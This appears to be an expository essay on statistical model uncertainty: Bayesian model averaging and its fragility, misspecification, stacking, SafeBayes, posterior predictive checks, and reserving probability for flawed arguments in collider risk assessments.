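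Oil prices are a harder case. In 1980, a Stanford University working group ran ten economic models under each of twelve scenarios. Under its reference scenario, the average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between the models implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper averaged over all twelve scenarios and added an allowance for prediction error within each model. The new forecast had a variance of 895, of which 354 came from the scenarios, 363 from the models and 178 from prediction error.

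Draper argued, plausibly, that people who had seen this wider forecast would have hedged more. But the average forecast moved further from the actual price, to about $46, and the actual price still fell just below the 1st percentile of the new distribution. None of the twelve scenarios had an average forecast below $29. Averaging can only combine forecasts that someone has made, and here nearly all of them were too high.

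Some statisticians who commented on the paper disliked putting probabilities on models at all. David Cox had written a report on the AIDS epidemic in England and Wales that set out the forecasts of 11 models side by side and discussed their merits in words. He doubted that a Bayesian assessment would have improved it, and worried about "importing an air of bogus quantification". Draper replied that officials with a limited budget must combine the forecasts somehow, and will do it by intuition if statisticians won't help. This is a good argument for having some numbers when a decision is due, but it doesn't show that the numbers measure how likely each model is to be true.

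### One prior in place of two models

The coin example suggests that the difference between parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty is largely a matter of how the problem is written down, although statisticians usually treat them as separate problems. The person could replace her two models with one in which θ can take any value from 0 to 1. Her prior would put probability 0.5 on θ = 0.5 and spread the other 0.5 evenly over the whole range. All her uncertainty would then be about a parameter.

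After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the probability that θ is exactly 0.5 is 0.326. The remaining 0.674 follows a Beta(9, 3) distribution. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.669, and the variance of that toss is 0.222. These numbers are all the same as before. The variance of θ now combines the contributions of parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty, but she can still separate them.

Conversely, she could divide the unknown-chance model into "biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails", each with its own prior probability. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) likewise describes the usual comparison of models as a division of one large parameter space into regions.

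Two of the comments on Draper's paper took opposite sides on this question. John Pratt thought the two kinds of uncertainty differ in mathematical form but not in principle. Alan Gelfand and Bani Mallick answered the suggestion that the distinction is merely verbal by arguing that a parameter has a meaning only within a structure, so it can make no sense to average its value over structures. In the Challenger models, for example, each curve has a number that measures the effect of temperature, but the number means something different for each shape of curve.

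Draper accepted that point about parameters and answered that the basic task is to predict things one can observe. All the models make predictions about the same O-rings, so one can always average those predictions. Gelfand and Mallick are right that some averages are meaningless, which limits what a statistician can usefully report. Updating still works the same way for models as for parameters, since in both cases the statistician multiplies a prior by a likelihood and rescales.

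### Eight heads followed by two tails

So far, the order of the tosses has not mattered. Suppose that the coin landed heads eight times in a row and then tails twice. The fair-coin model gives this sequence a probability of 1/1024, as it does every sequence of ten tosses. The unknown-chance model gives it 1/495, as it does every sequence with eight heads. The posterior probabilities are still 0.326 and 0.674, and the prediction is still 0.669. Given eight heads, both models make all 45 possible orders equally probable, so the order is not evidence for either model. Merging the two models into one prior doesn't change this, because the merged model also makes those orders equally probable.

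She might well notice the pattern anyway. Only 2 of the 45 orders have all the heads together and all the tails together, so she may suspect that someone switched the coin. To test that suspicion against the evidence, she needs a model in which the chance of heads can change.

Suppose she had listed such a model before the first toss. In it, the chance changes exactly once, the change is equally likely to come at any of the nine points between tosses, and the chances before and after it have independent uniform priors. The marginal likelihood of eight heads followed by two tails is then about 1/135, more than three and a half times that of the unknown-chance model. With prior probabilities of one third each, the posterior probabilities are 0.71 for the changing-chance model, 0.19 for the unknown-chance model and 0.09 for the fair coin. Adding this model lowers the probability of heads on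 the next toss from about two thirds in her original calculation to 0.44, so tails is now more probable.

Updating works the same way for all the models on the list, whatever we call them, but it gives no probability to models that are not on the list. This difference is much larger than any that came from moving uncertainty between parameters and models.

A longer list helps, but it can't include everything. Draper considered what it would take to make no structural assumptions about a series of heads and tails. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and a completely general model gives each a separate probability, which leaves 1,023 numbers to estimate from ten observations. If we assume that the tosses are independent and the chance of heads is constant, there is only one number to estimate. Without those assumptions, collecting more data makes the shortfall worse, because each extra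 toss doubles the number of sequences but adds only one observation. Draper concluded that statisticians will always have to give prior probability 0 to most possible structures.

The changing-chance model needed no new ontology, since it uses the same tosses, heads and tails. But if the coin can land on its edge, even a completely general model of heads and tails omits that outcome.

### Why model probabilities are fragile

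Even among listed models, posterior probabilities can depend heavily on choices that seem unimportant. Suppose an experiment estimates a drug's effect at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.4. A researcher compares a model in which the drug has no effect with one in which the effect is unknown and has a normal prior centred on zero. She has little idea how large the effect might be, so she makes the prior wide. The table shows the posterior probabilities for three prior widths if the two models start with equal probability.

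| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated effect, if there is one | Bayes factor for an effect | Posterior probability of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.91 | 0.475 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.0091 | 0.009 |

Within the model that allows an effect, the width of the prior hardly changes the estimate, because all three priors are almost flat between 0 and 2, the range the data support. But each time the prior becomes ten times as wide, the odds in favour of an effect fall by a factor of about ten. A wider prior puts more of its probability on effects of 50 or 500, which the data rule out, and leaves less for effects near 1. The marginal likelihood averages over the whole prior, so it falls in proportion. Yao and colleagues give a similar example, and Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, say the main trouble with Bayes factors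 is that they depend strongly on features of the prior that have almost no influence on the estimates.

The result can be defended if a researcher really believed that effects in the hundreds were likely, because the data would then count against her theory and its probability should fall. Dan Simpson, one of Yao's co-authors, took roughly this view in the comments under Vehtari's post *Stacking, pseudo-BMA, and AIC type weights for combining Bayesian predictive distributions*, where he called the sensitivity "a good thing". But people often choose a wide prior because they have no firm belief about the size of an effect and expect the data to settle it. They may not care whether the width is 100 or 1,000, even though changing it from one to the other lowers the probability of an effect from 8% to 1%.

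The result of averaging also depends on how the list of models is drawn up. John Tukey, who also commented on Draper's paper, objected that averaging would give narrower limits if the list had twelve models with narrow limits and similar forecasts instead of three. Draper agreed that models with nearly the same predictions should split a prior probability between them. In the coin example, if the fair-coin model appeared twice and all three entries had equal priors, its total posterior probability would rise from 0.33 to 0.49. An exact duplicate is easy to spot, but it is often unclear whether two similar models should count as one or two.

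The merged prior for the coin has these problems too, so they don't depend on calling the hypotheses separate models. They arise when a prior puts a lump of probability on one precise value and spreads the rest over a wide range, because the result depends on how thinly the rest is spread. A prior without the lump avoids much of the problem. For example, if the researcher thinks the drug probably has a small effect, she can use a single smooth prior concentrated near zero and ask how large the effect is instead of whether it exists.

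### Gelman's case for staying within a model

The statistician Andrew Gelman separates the two levels more sharply than most Bayesians. In a 2007 blog post, he wrote that he uses Bayesian inference to express his uncertainty within a model but not between models. He proposes a model, makes predictions from it, compares them with the data, and changes the model where it fits badly.

His main reason is that in social science and public health, where he does most of his work, no model could be correct. There is little point in computing the probability that a model is true if we already know it is false. He would say that Newton's laws fitted what people knew in 1850, and that physicists later concentrated on the places where they didn't fit. He doesn't find it useful to say that the probability of the laws was 99% in 1850, 50% in 1900 and 0.01% by 1920. He also objects that Bayes factors depend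 on parts of the prior that the data cannot test. When he has two plausible models, he prefers to build a third that includes both as special cases.

Gelman and Shalizi describe an example from a study of income and voting in the United States. In their first model, some states were more Republican than others, but being richer made people more likely to vote Republican by the same amount in every state. They plotted the survey responses against the fitted curves and saw that the model did not fit. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that either model was true. Comparing the two models might have favoured the second, but only after someone had thought of letting the effect vary, and the plots prompted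 them to do that.

A reader commenting on Gelman's post pointed out a weakness in the argument from false models. If the model is false, the uncertainty calculated within it is also suspect. Gelman conceded that the distinction was less sharp than he had implied. Since he doesn't accept any of his models, he can't unconditionally accept the inferences he draws within them, and he said he had no great answer to this. The merged prior for the coin supports the reader's objection, because the same calculation cannot be reliable under one description and unreliable under another.

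Averaging also has practical support. In the discussion of Draper's paper, David Madigan reported that, for most of the data sets he and his colleagues had analysed, averaging over models predicted new data better than any single model an analyst might reasonably have chosen. Gelman acknowledged that Adrian Raftery, who worked with Madigan, does excellent applied work using model averaging.

Gelman's argument about sensitivity to priors is stronger, since wide priors do less harm to estimates than to comparisons of models. Checking a model against data, as he does, can also reveal that the whole list of models is inadequate, which averaging cannot do. The person with the coin might discover this on seeing eight heads and then two tails. The check would give her a reason to look for a better model, though it would not supply one.

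### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification in economics

Economists who study decisions draw similar distinctions. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) builds on work by Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci, who divided uncertainty into risk, model ambiguity and model misspecification. Risk is chance variation within a known probability model. Model ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several stated models is right, and misspecification is uncertainty about whether the right one is among them. In this literature a model is a single probability distribution, so each possible chance of heads is a separate model. Parameter uncertainty and uncertainty between stated models therefore both count as model ambiguity.

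The traditional theory of rational choice treats all these layers alike. The decision-maker gives each model a probability and chooses the action with the highest average utility. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Marinacci proposed a rule that treats misspecification separately. As Aydogan and colleagues set it out, the value of an action is

the minimum, over all probability distributions p, of [expected utility under p + cost of p].

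The penalty on a distribution p grows with its distance from the nearest model on the list. A cautious decision-maker therefore considers distributions that nobody listed, but takes them less seriously the further they are from the listed ones. She doesn't have to give the unlisted distributions a probability, but she does have to know the possible outcomes, because every p is a distribution over the same set of states. The rule could protect her against a coin whose chance of heads changes after the eighth toss, but not against one that lands on its edge if that outcome isn't in the set.

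Aydogan and colleagues tested whether people actually respond to the layers differently. They asked 125 students at Bocconi University in Italy to value bets on the colour of a card. Each student chose red or black and would win €20 if a card from a randomly chosen deck had that colour. The decks came from piles that differed in what the students knew about them:

- For risk in two stages, half the decks in the pile were all red and half were all black.
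- For model ambiguity, every deck was all red or all black, but the students did not know how many there were of each.
- For misspecification, at least half the decks were all red or all black, in unknown proportions. The others, if there were any, could have some different mixture.

In a second version, the known decks had 25% or 75% black cards instead of 0% or 100%. The students chose between each bet and various sums of money, which showed how much they thought the bet was worth.

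Since the students picked the winning colour themselves and had no reason to expect more cards of one colour than the other, a standard Bayesian would give every bet a 50% chance of winning and value them all the same. But on average, the students were willing to give up 8.4% of the expected payoff of €10 to avoid model ambiguity, and a further 5.3% to avoid misspecification. The evidence for the misspecification premium is weaker. In the version with 25% and 75% black cards, it was only €0.37 and statistically significant only at the 10% level.

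The two-stage bets might have confused the students, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 84 people at an international congress of actuaries, who assess risks for a living. The students had also seen all the bets one after another, which might have encouraged them to value each differently. The researchers therefore ran an online version in which they divided 740 participants into three groups and showed each group only one of the three kinds of pile. The combined premium for ambiguity and misspecification was 13.1% among the actuaries and 11.2% online, compared with 10.5% among the students.

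When the researchers classified the students individually, about 20% valued the bets as the traditional theory predicts, and 72% distinguished between the layers. This is good evidence that many people do not treat doubt about a list as another probability to average over. It does not show that they are right, since a defender of the traditional theory could say that they were paying to avoid a difference that did not affect their chances.

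The experiment also tests only a mild kind of misspecification. The participants did not know what was in the unlisted decks, but they knew that every card would be red or black, so they could describe each possible deck in advance. Aydogan and colleagues expect misspecification to matter more in real decisions, where it arises because every model simplifies something complicated. People facing those decisions may not know what corresponds to a deck.

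## What happens when every model on the list is false

Bayesian model averaging produces weights that add up to 1 even if every model on the list is false. What the weights are worth depends on how the list relates to the true source of the data. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three settings in their textbook *Bayesian Theory*, and Yao and colleagues define them as follows, with M standing for the list of models:

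- In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the list, although nobody knows which one it is.
- In an M-complete problem, the true model is not on the list. The statistician has a fuller model that she believes, but she uses the listed ones because they are easier to compute with or to explain.
- In an M-open problem, she knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down, perhaps because it is too difficult or she lacks the time or expertise.

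Suppose the list has two models of a coin, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and one with a 0.7. The problem is M-closed if the coin came from a box that holds only those two kinds of coin. It is M-complete if the statistician thinks the chance could be anything from 0 to 1 and uses two values for simplicity. It is M-open if she suspects that the coin has no constant chance of heads and has no idea what model to use instead.

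Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, draw the line between M-complete and M-open problems differently. They call a problem M-complete if a true model exists but is too complicated to write down, and M-open only if there is no true model even to imagine. Their example of an M-open problem is predicting the sequence of letters in the collected works of Shakespeare. One could use the first thousand letters to predict the next and do better than guessing, but it makes no sense to look for the probability distribution that generated the plays. The distinction matters for the theory that follows because a model can be close to the truth only if a true distribution exists.

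### The closest wrong model

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where the posterior goes when no listed model is true. As data accumulate, it concentrates on the listed models closest to the true distribution, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If q is the true distribution and p is a model, the divergence is

D(q, p) = sum over all outcomes x of q(x) × log[q(x) / p(x)].

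The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average amount, per observation, by which the log-probability under the true distribution exceeds the log-probability under the model. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that can happen, so a coin that sometimes lands on its edge is infinitely far from every model that allows only heads and tails.

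Suppose the coin is actually fair. With natural logarithms, its divergence from the 0.4 model is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) = 0.0204,

and from the 0.7 model it is 0.0872. The 0.4 model is closer, so Berk's result implies that the posterior will settle on it.

If a coin is fair and the list has one model that gives heads a probability of 0.4 and another that gives it 0.7, updating quickly favours the 0.4 model. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of that model by 0.4/0.7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, even odds have become (8/7)⁵⁰, or about 794 to 1. Gelman and Shalizi explain that a model's posterior probability shrinks at a rate set by how much its divergence from the true distribution exceeds the smallest divergence on the list. Here the divergences are 0.0872 for the 0.7 model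 and 0.0204 for the 0.4 model, and exp[100 × (0.0872 − 0.0204)] gives the same odds apart from rounding.

The averaged prediction for the next toss is therefore 0.4004. With 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds would be about 10²⁹ to 1 and the prediction would still be 0.40. The extra data would make the statistician more certain, but her prediction would be no closer to 0.5.

These odds are correct, because the 0.4 model makes the tosses 794 times as probable as the 0.7 model does. But they only compare the two models and don't measure how well the 0.4 model fits the tosses. A fair coin makes the 100 tosses about 7.7 times as probable as the 0.4 model does, so if she had listed all three with equal priors, the fair coin would now have a probability of 0.88. The odds between two wrong models can also vary greatly by chance. If the fair coin had happened to land heads 60 times, the odds would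 have been about 350 to 1 in favour of the 0.7 model.

The posterior odds never stop swinging if two listed models are equally close to the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a fair coin and two models that put the chance of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. In more than a third of runs of 100 tosses, one side comes up at least 55 times, and the odds then favor one model by at least a million to one, although both are equally bad. Berk showed that in general the posterior need not converge when several listed models are equally close to the truth, and Gelman and Shalizi note that it can alternate between them forever.

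Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the distributions closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence for a much wider class of models, including some with infinitely many parameters. These theorems need technical conditions. Gelman and Shalizi also point out that the closest model by this measure may have badly wrong values for the quantities a statistician cares about, and may not even give the best predictions.

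### Stacking

Weights of 2/3 on the 0.4 model and 1/3 on the 0.7 model would have predicted exactly 0.5. Model averaging doesn't find them because it compares how well each model accounts for all 100 tosses together, on the assumption that one of the two produced every toss. Stacking is a method that drops this assumption and chooses whichever weights predict best. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for predictions that are single numbers, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions. It has three steps:

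1. For each model and each data point, fit the model to all the other data and record the probability it gives to the point left out.
2. Find the weights, none negative and together adding up to 1, that maximise the average logarithm of the weighted probability of the left-out points.
3. Fit every model to all the data and combine their predictions with these weights.

In symbols, the second step maximises

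(1/n) × sum over i of log[sum over k of wₖ × P(yᵢ given Mₖ and the other data)].

Leaving each point out in turn matters because a flexible model can fit the data it has already seen without predicting anything new. The two coin models have no parameters to fit, so leaving a toss out changes nothing. If w is the weight on the 0.4 model, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.7 − 0.3w, and the quantity to maximise is

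0.5 × log(0.7 − 0.3w) + 0.5 × log(0.3 + 0.3w).

The maximum score is −0.693, at w = 2/3, compared with −0.713 for the weights from model averaging. Stacking is also less sensitive to the data here. With 60 heads instead of 50, the 0.4 model's stacking weight would have fallen from 2/3 to 1/3, but its posterior probability would have fallen from 0.999 to 0.003.

The weight of 2/3 is not the probability that the 0.4 model is true. If the statistician wants to predict the number of heads in the next 100 tosses and applies the weights once to the whole batch, she will expect about 40 heads with probability 2/3 and about 70 with probability 1/3, which is a bad forecast for a fair coin. She has to apply the weights separately to each toss, because they were the best weights for predicting one toss at a time. Stacking also can't produce a chance of heads outside the range of the models on the list.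 If the coin's chance of heads were 0.9, the best stacking could do would be to put all the weight on the 0.7 model.

Yao and colleagues compared stacking with model averaging in simulations. In the simplest simulation, the data came from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the list had eight normal distributions with variance 1 and whole-number means from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, averaging put all its weight on the model with mean 3. Stacking combined several models and predicted new data better at all but the smallest sample sizes. Adding extra copies of the model with mean 4 made averaging worse but left stacking's predictions unchanged, which answers Tukey's worry about lists padded with similar models. Stacking still could not recover the true distribution, because any mixture of models with different means on this list has a variance greater than 1.

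Yao and colleagues then simulated an outcome that depended on 15 variables. When each listed model used only one of the variables, so that all were false, stacking predicted best of the seven methods they tried, at sample sizes from 5 to 200. In a second version, the models used the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all 15, which put the true model on the list and should have suited averaging. With large samples, nearly all the methods put their weight on the full model, but averaging did not, because it was sensitive to the wide priors on the parameters. Stacking was unstable in very small samples. To avoid refitting each model once for every data point, they approximate the probability of each left-out point from a single fit, and they found the approximation poor with fewer than about five data points per parameter.

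Other comparisons are less favourable to stacking. Clarke and colleagues tested five methods on problems where the truth was too complicated for any listed model. Their own method, which takes the median of the models' predictions weighted by approximate posterior probability, generally did best. On the two coins, it would predict 0.4. So each team found that its own method did best in its own simulations, and the ranking probably depends on the kind of problem. Clarke and colleagues also found that when the truth was complicated enough, methods could fall back on the simplest or the most complex model on the list.

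Stacking chooses model weights by testing predictions rather than by applying Bayes's theorem, but it can still be seen as a Bayesian decision about how to predict. *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings* (Le and Clarke, 2017) proves that, with enough data, the stacking weights also minimise a posterior expected loss. This interpretation does not require believing that any listed model is true.

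Gelman, who worked on stacking with Yao, wrote in a post on *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)* that testing on left-out data can be noisy. He said he still prefers to build a larger model that includes the listed ones, an approach he calls continuous model expansion. For the coin, she could let the chance of heads take any value from 0 to 1. With a uniform prior, ordinary updating on 50 heads in 100 tosses then gives a prediction of exactly 0.5. Gelman and Shalizi give a less trivial example from political science, with one model in which voters prefer the party nearest to them and another in which they prefer a party that leans strongly in their direction. They would build a model in which voters care about both.

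But a larger model can be hard to construct and fit. Yao and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on three variables and listed three models with one variable each. They compared stacking with a mixture model that estimated the weights and parameters together. With sample sizes of 4 to 50, the mixture model took about 30 times as long to run and predicted worse than stacking.

### A regression that gets worse

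With the coins, the posterior at least settled on the better of two wrong models. In an ordinary statistical problem, it can go a long time without settling on the best model available. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) tested Bayesian linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables. In their simulations, only four variables affected the outcome, each with a weight of 0.1. The 51 models on the list used from 0 to 50 of the variables, and all of them assumed that the random noise in the outcome had the same variance for every data point.

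In one condition this assumption was correct, and the noise variance was 1/40. In the other, the computer simulated a fair coin toss before generating each data point. On heads, it set all the variables and the outcome to exactly zero. On tails, it generated the point as before but with a noise variance of 1/20. The average variance was still 1/40, and the model with the right four variables was still the closest on the list and the best for prediction. The points at zero look harmless because they lie exactly where the correct weights predict.

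Bayesian averaging did very well when the assumption was correct, but when it was false, averaging favoured models with far too many variables. Up to about 100 data points, its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best listed model, and it overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when the list included models with up to 100 variables. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it might never recover with infinitely many models. They did not prove this, although Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial problem.

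This happened because a mixture of models could represent how the noise varied, from none at the zero points to a lot elsewhere, although no single model on the list could. The mixture combined many overfitted models, which agreed near zero and disagreed elsewhere. It therefore gave the data high probability, which is what the posterior favors, but it predicted the outcome itself poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, after about 90 data points, the mixture led the best single model by a margin that would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, if the statistician's model and prior had been right.

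Their repair is to learn more slowly. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior is proportional to prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. To choose η, their SafeBayes method tries a range of values. For each value, it goes through the data in order, updates on the points so far, and measures how well a distribution drawn at random from the posterior would predict the next point on average. It picks the η with the best total score. Because it scores the distributions one by one and not as a mixture, hypercompression does not improve the score. In a simpler version of the experiment with 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4. SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary updating when the assumption about noise was correct, and far better when it was false. Choosing η by standard Bayesian methods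 did not work.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen", but the problem persisted on a smaller scale when they moved the easy points away from zero and gave them a little noise. They also cite work by Rianne de Heide that found substantial improvements from SafeBayes on several real data sets. Their experiment is good evidence that a false assumption that seems harmless can do serious damage, but weaker evidence about how often this happens. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot fix some problems caused by misspecification.

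The two coins show one such limit. SafeBayes is designed to find the best single distribution on the list, and here the best one is not good enough. A learning rate of 0.4 would reduce the odds after 100 tosses from 794:1 to about 14:1 and move the prediction from 0.40 to 0.42. This is less overconfident, but with any fixed learning rate above zero, the prediction would still approach 0.4 as the tosses continued.

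### How to notice a misfit

To find out what is wrong with her models, the statistician can use a posterior predictive check, which compares the actual data with data simulated from the fitted model. Stacking and a lower learning rate don't show her this. Gelman and Shalizi, who credit earlier work by George Box (1980) and Donald Rubin (1984), reason that if the model is a good account of how the data arose, it should be able to generate data that look like them.

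The person who began with a uniform prior and saw eight heads followed by two tails has a Beta(9, 3) posterior for the chance of heads. To check her model, she draws a chance of heads from this posterior, simulates ten tosses with it, and records some feature of the result. She repeats this thousands of times and counts how often that feature is at least as extreme in the simulations as in the real tosses.

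She has to decide which feature of the simulations to compare with the real sequence. If she counts heads, about 55% of the simulations have eight or more, so nothing looks wrong, as expected when the model was fitted to the number of heads. She could instead count how often the result switches from heads to tails or back. The real sequence has one switch, and about 18% of the simulations have one or none, often because they consist almost entirely of heads. If she looks only at simulations with exactly eight heads, the figure falls to 2 in 45, or about 4%. Ten tosses are too few to establish whether order matters. If there had been 80 heads followed by 20 tails, the simulations would average 32 switches and fewer than one in a million would have only one, so the model's assumption that order doesn't matter would clearly be wrong.

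A check would also have helped with the two coins. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, almost all the posterior probability is on the 0.4 model, and only about 3% of simulations from the posterior have 50 heads or more. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, fewer than one in a hundred million simulations have 500 heads or more. The evidence that both models are wrong therefore grows as the odds in favour of the 0.4 model grow.

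Gelman and Shalizi usually prefer graphs to such percentages, since a graph can show what kind of mistake the model makes. Gelman and Gary King studied how redrawing the electoral districts of American state legislatures affects one party's advantage over the other. They began with the usual assumption that redistricting shifts this advantage by the same amount everywhere. A plot showed that the advantage before an election predicted the advantage afterwards much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. They changed the model and concluded instead that the main effect of redistricting was to reduce the advantage of whichever party had one.

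### Is checking a model part of Bayesian inference?

Gelman and Shalizi describe their method as "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". Updating always leaves the listed models with a total probability of 1, but a check can lead a statistician to give up all of them, even if she has no alternative. Gelman and Shalizi also report meeting Bayesian statisticians who saw no point in checking, because they thought a model expresses subjective beliefs and so cannot be tested.

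The opposing view is that a model check is a shortcut to updating in a larger model. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who held that tests without an alternative have no place in Bayesian statistics. He argued that an analyst willing to consider models outside her list should add them and compute the posterior over the larger list. Kruschke (2013), in a reply titled *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agreed that checks let an analyst look beyond the models she started with, but argued that she can do the checking within Bayesian inference.

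The coin example partly supports this view. Suppose the person had given a prior probability of one in a million to the model in which the chance of heads changes once. A run of 80 heads followed by 20 tails is more than 10¹⁷ times as probable under that model as under a constant unknown chance, so updating would have made the model practically certain. Someone who left the model out and added it after noticing the misfit would reach the same conclusion with less work at the start.

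With eight heads and two tails, the two procedures can give different results. The changing-chance model makes this sequence only 3.7 times as probable as a constant unknown chance does. If it had a prior of 1%, with the rest on the constant chance, its posterior would be less than 4%. When it was one of three models with equal priors, its posterior was 0.71. Someone who thinks of the model only after seeing the tosses may well give it a large prior because it fits them, and so count the same evidence twice. To reason like someone who had listed it from the start, she would have to divide that prior among this model and all the other patterns she might have noticed, such as strict alternation or a head on every third toss.

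Gelman and Shalizi reply that a prior covering every model compatible with what we know would be "a mess we simply could not work with". Very flexible models don't remove the difficulty, because they make assumptions of their own, for instance about which observations are independent. This is a strong objection to the idea that the statistician had the larger model all along, but a weaker one to Kruschke's view. Once the statistician has written down an expanded model, she can evaluate it by ordinary updating, as Gelman himself does when he fits his new models.

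Bayesian updating has no counterpart for the stage when someone has lost confidence in every model she has and does not yet have a better one. Gelman and Shalizi compare this stage with physics at the start of the twentieth century. The orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect and several other results did not fit Newtonian physics, and it was clear that some part of the theory would have to change, though relativity and quantum mechanics were not yet available.

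## Reserving probability for what has not been thought of

Someone who divides all her probability among the models on her list has nowhere to move it if she loses confidence in every one of them. She can avoid this by reserving some probability from the start for the possibility that the truth is not on the list. The algebra is simple, but it is much harder to decide how much to reserve and what she should expect to observe if none of the listed models is true.

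### The chance that an argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this idea to scientific reports about catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound, and its authors may have made a mistake. With X for the catastrophe and A for the proposition that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

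P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

This follows from the probability axioms. Suppose the reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If a refined calculation lowered the reported figure to one in a trillion, the reader's total would fall by only 0.1%.

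Ord and colleagues used retractions to check whether 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a flaw. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large biomedical database, but Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound on the share of flawed papers because many are never retracted, though they acknowledge that errors may be rarer in the hard sciences.

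For ordinary risks the correction is negligible, since an extra one in a million makes no difference to a risk of 10%. The correction can also go in either direction, because it moves the reader's total from the reported figure towards P(X given not-A). That nearly always means upwards if the reported figure is tiny and downwards if it is close to 1. The blogger Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, distinguishes the confidence a model produces from the confidence one should have after allowing for flaws in the model. In his example, the election forecasters at FiveThirtyEight build a model that gives the incumbent more than a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case she would consider the race even. Her confidence in the incumbent is then 99.5%, which leaves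 a one in 200 chance of defeat, compared with less than one in a billion under the model.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can go wrong into errors in the calculations, in the model, and in the theory behind the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory left out the additional heat from radioactivity, which he did not know about.

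The usual distinction between model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty leaves out calculation errors and failures of theory. Kelvin's case is the closest to a missing concept. Even if he had checked every step of his calculation and averaged over every cooling model a physicist of his time would have listed, none of those models would have included radioactive heating.

### Two particle colliders

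Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Dar, De Rújula and a colleague used the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space to calculate a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

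The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if such disasters are common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The episode supports a fairly high value for P(not-A), since experts had relied on a flawed argument for years, but not for P(X given not-A), since the corrected argument was no less reassuring than the original.

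The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had not published any probability for this, but Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a major analysis of the risk, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small adds almost nothing to the total probability of disaster. If the analysis had a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and disaster then had a one in a billion chance, the possibility of a flaw would contribute 10⁻¹⁸ to the total, more than 10²² times as much as Mangano's figure.

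Ord and colleagues asked how small the second term would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million, given the world population of about 6.5 billion at the time. If only one in 10,000 arguments as good as this one contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

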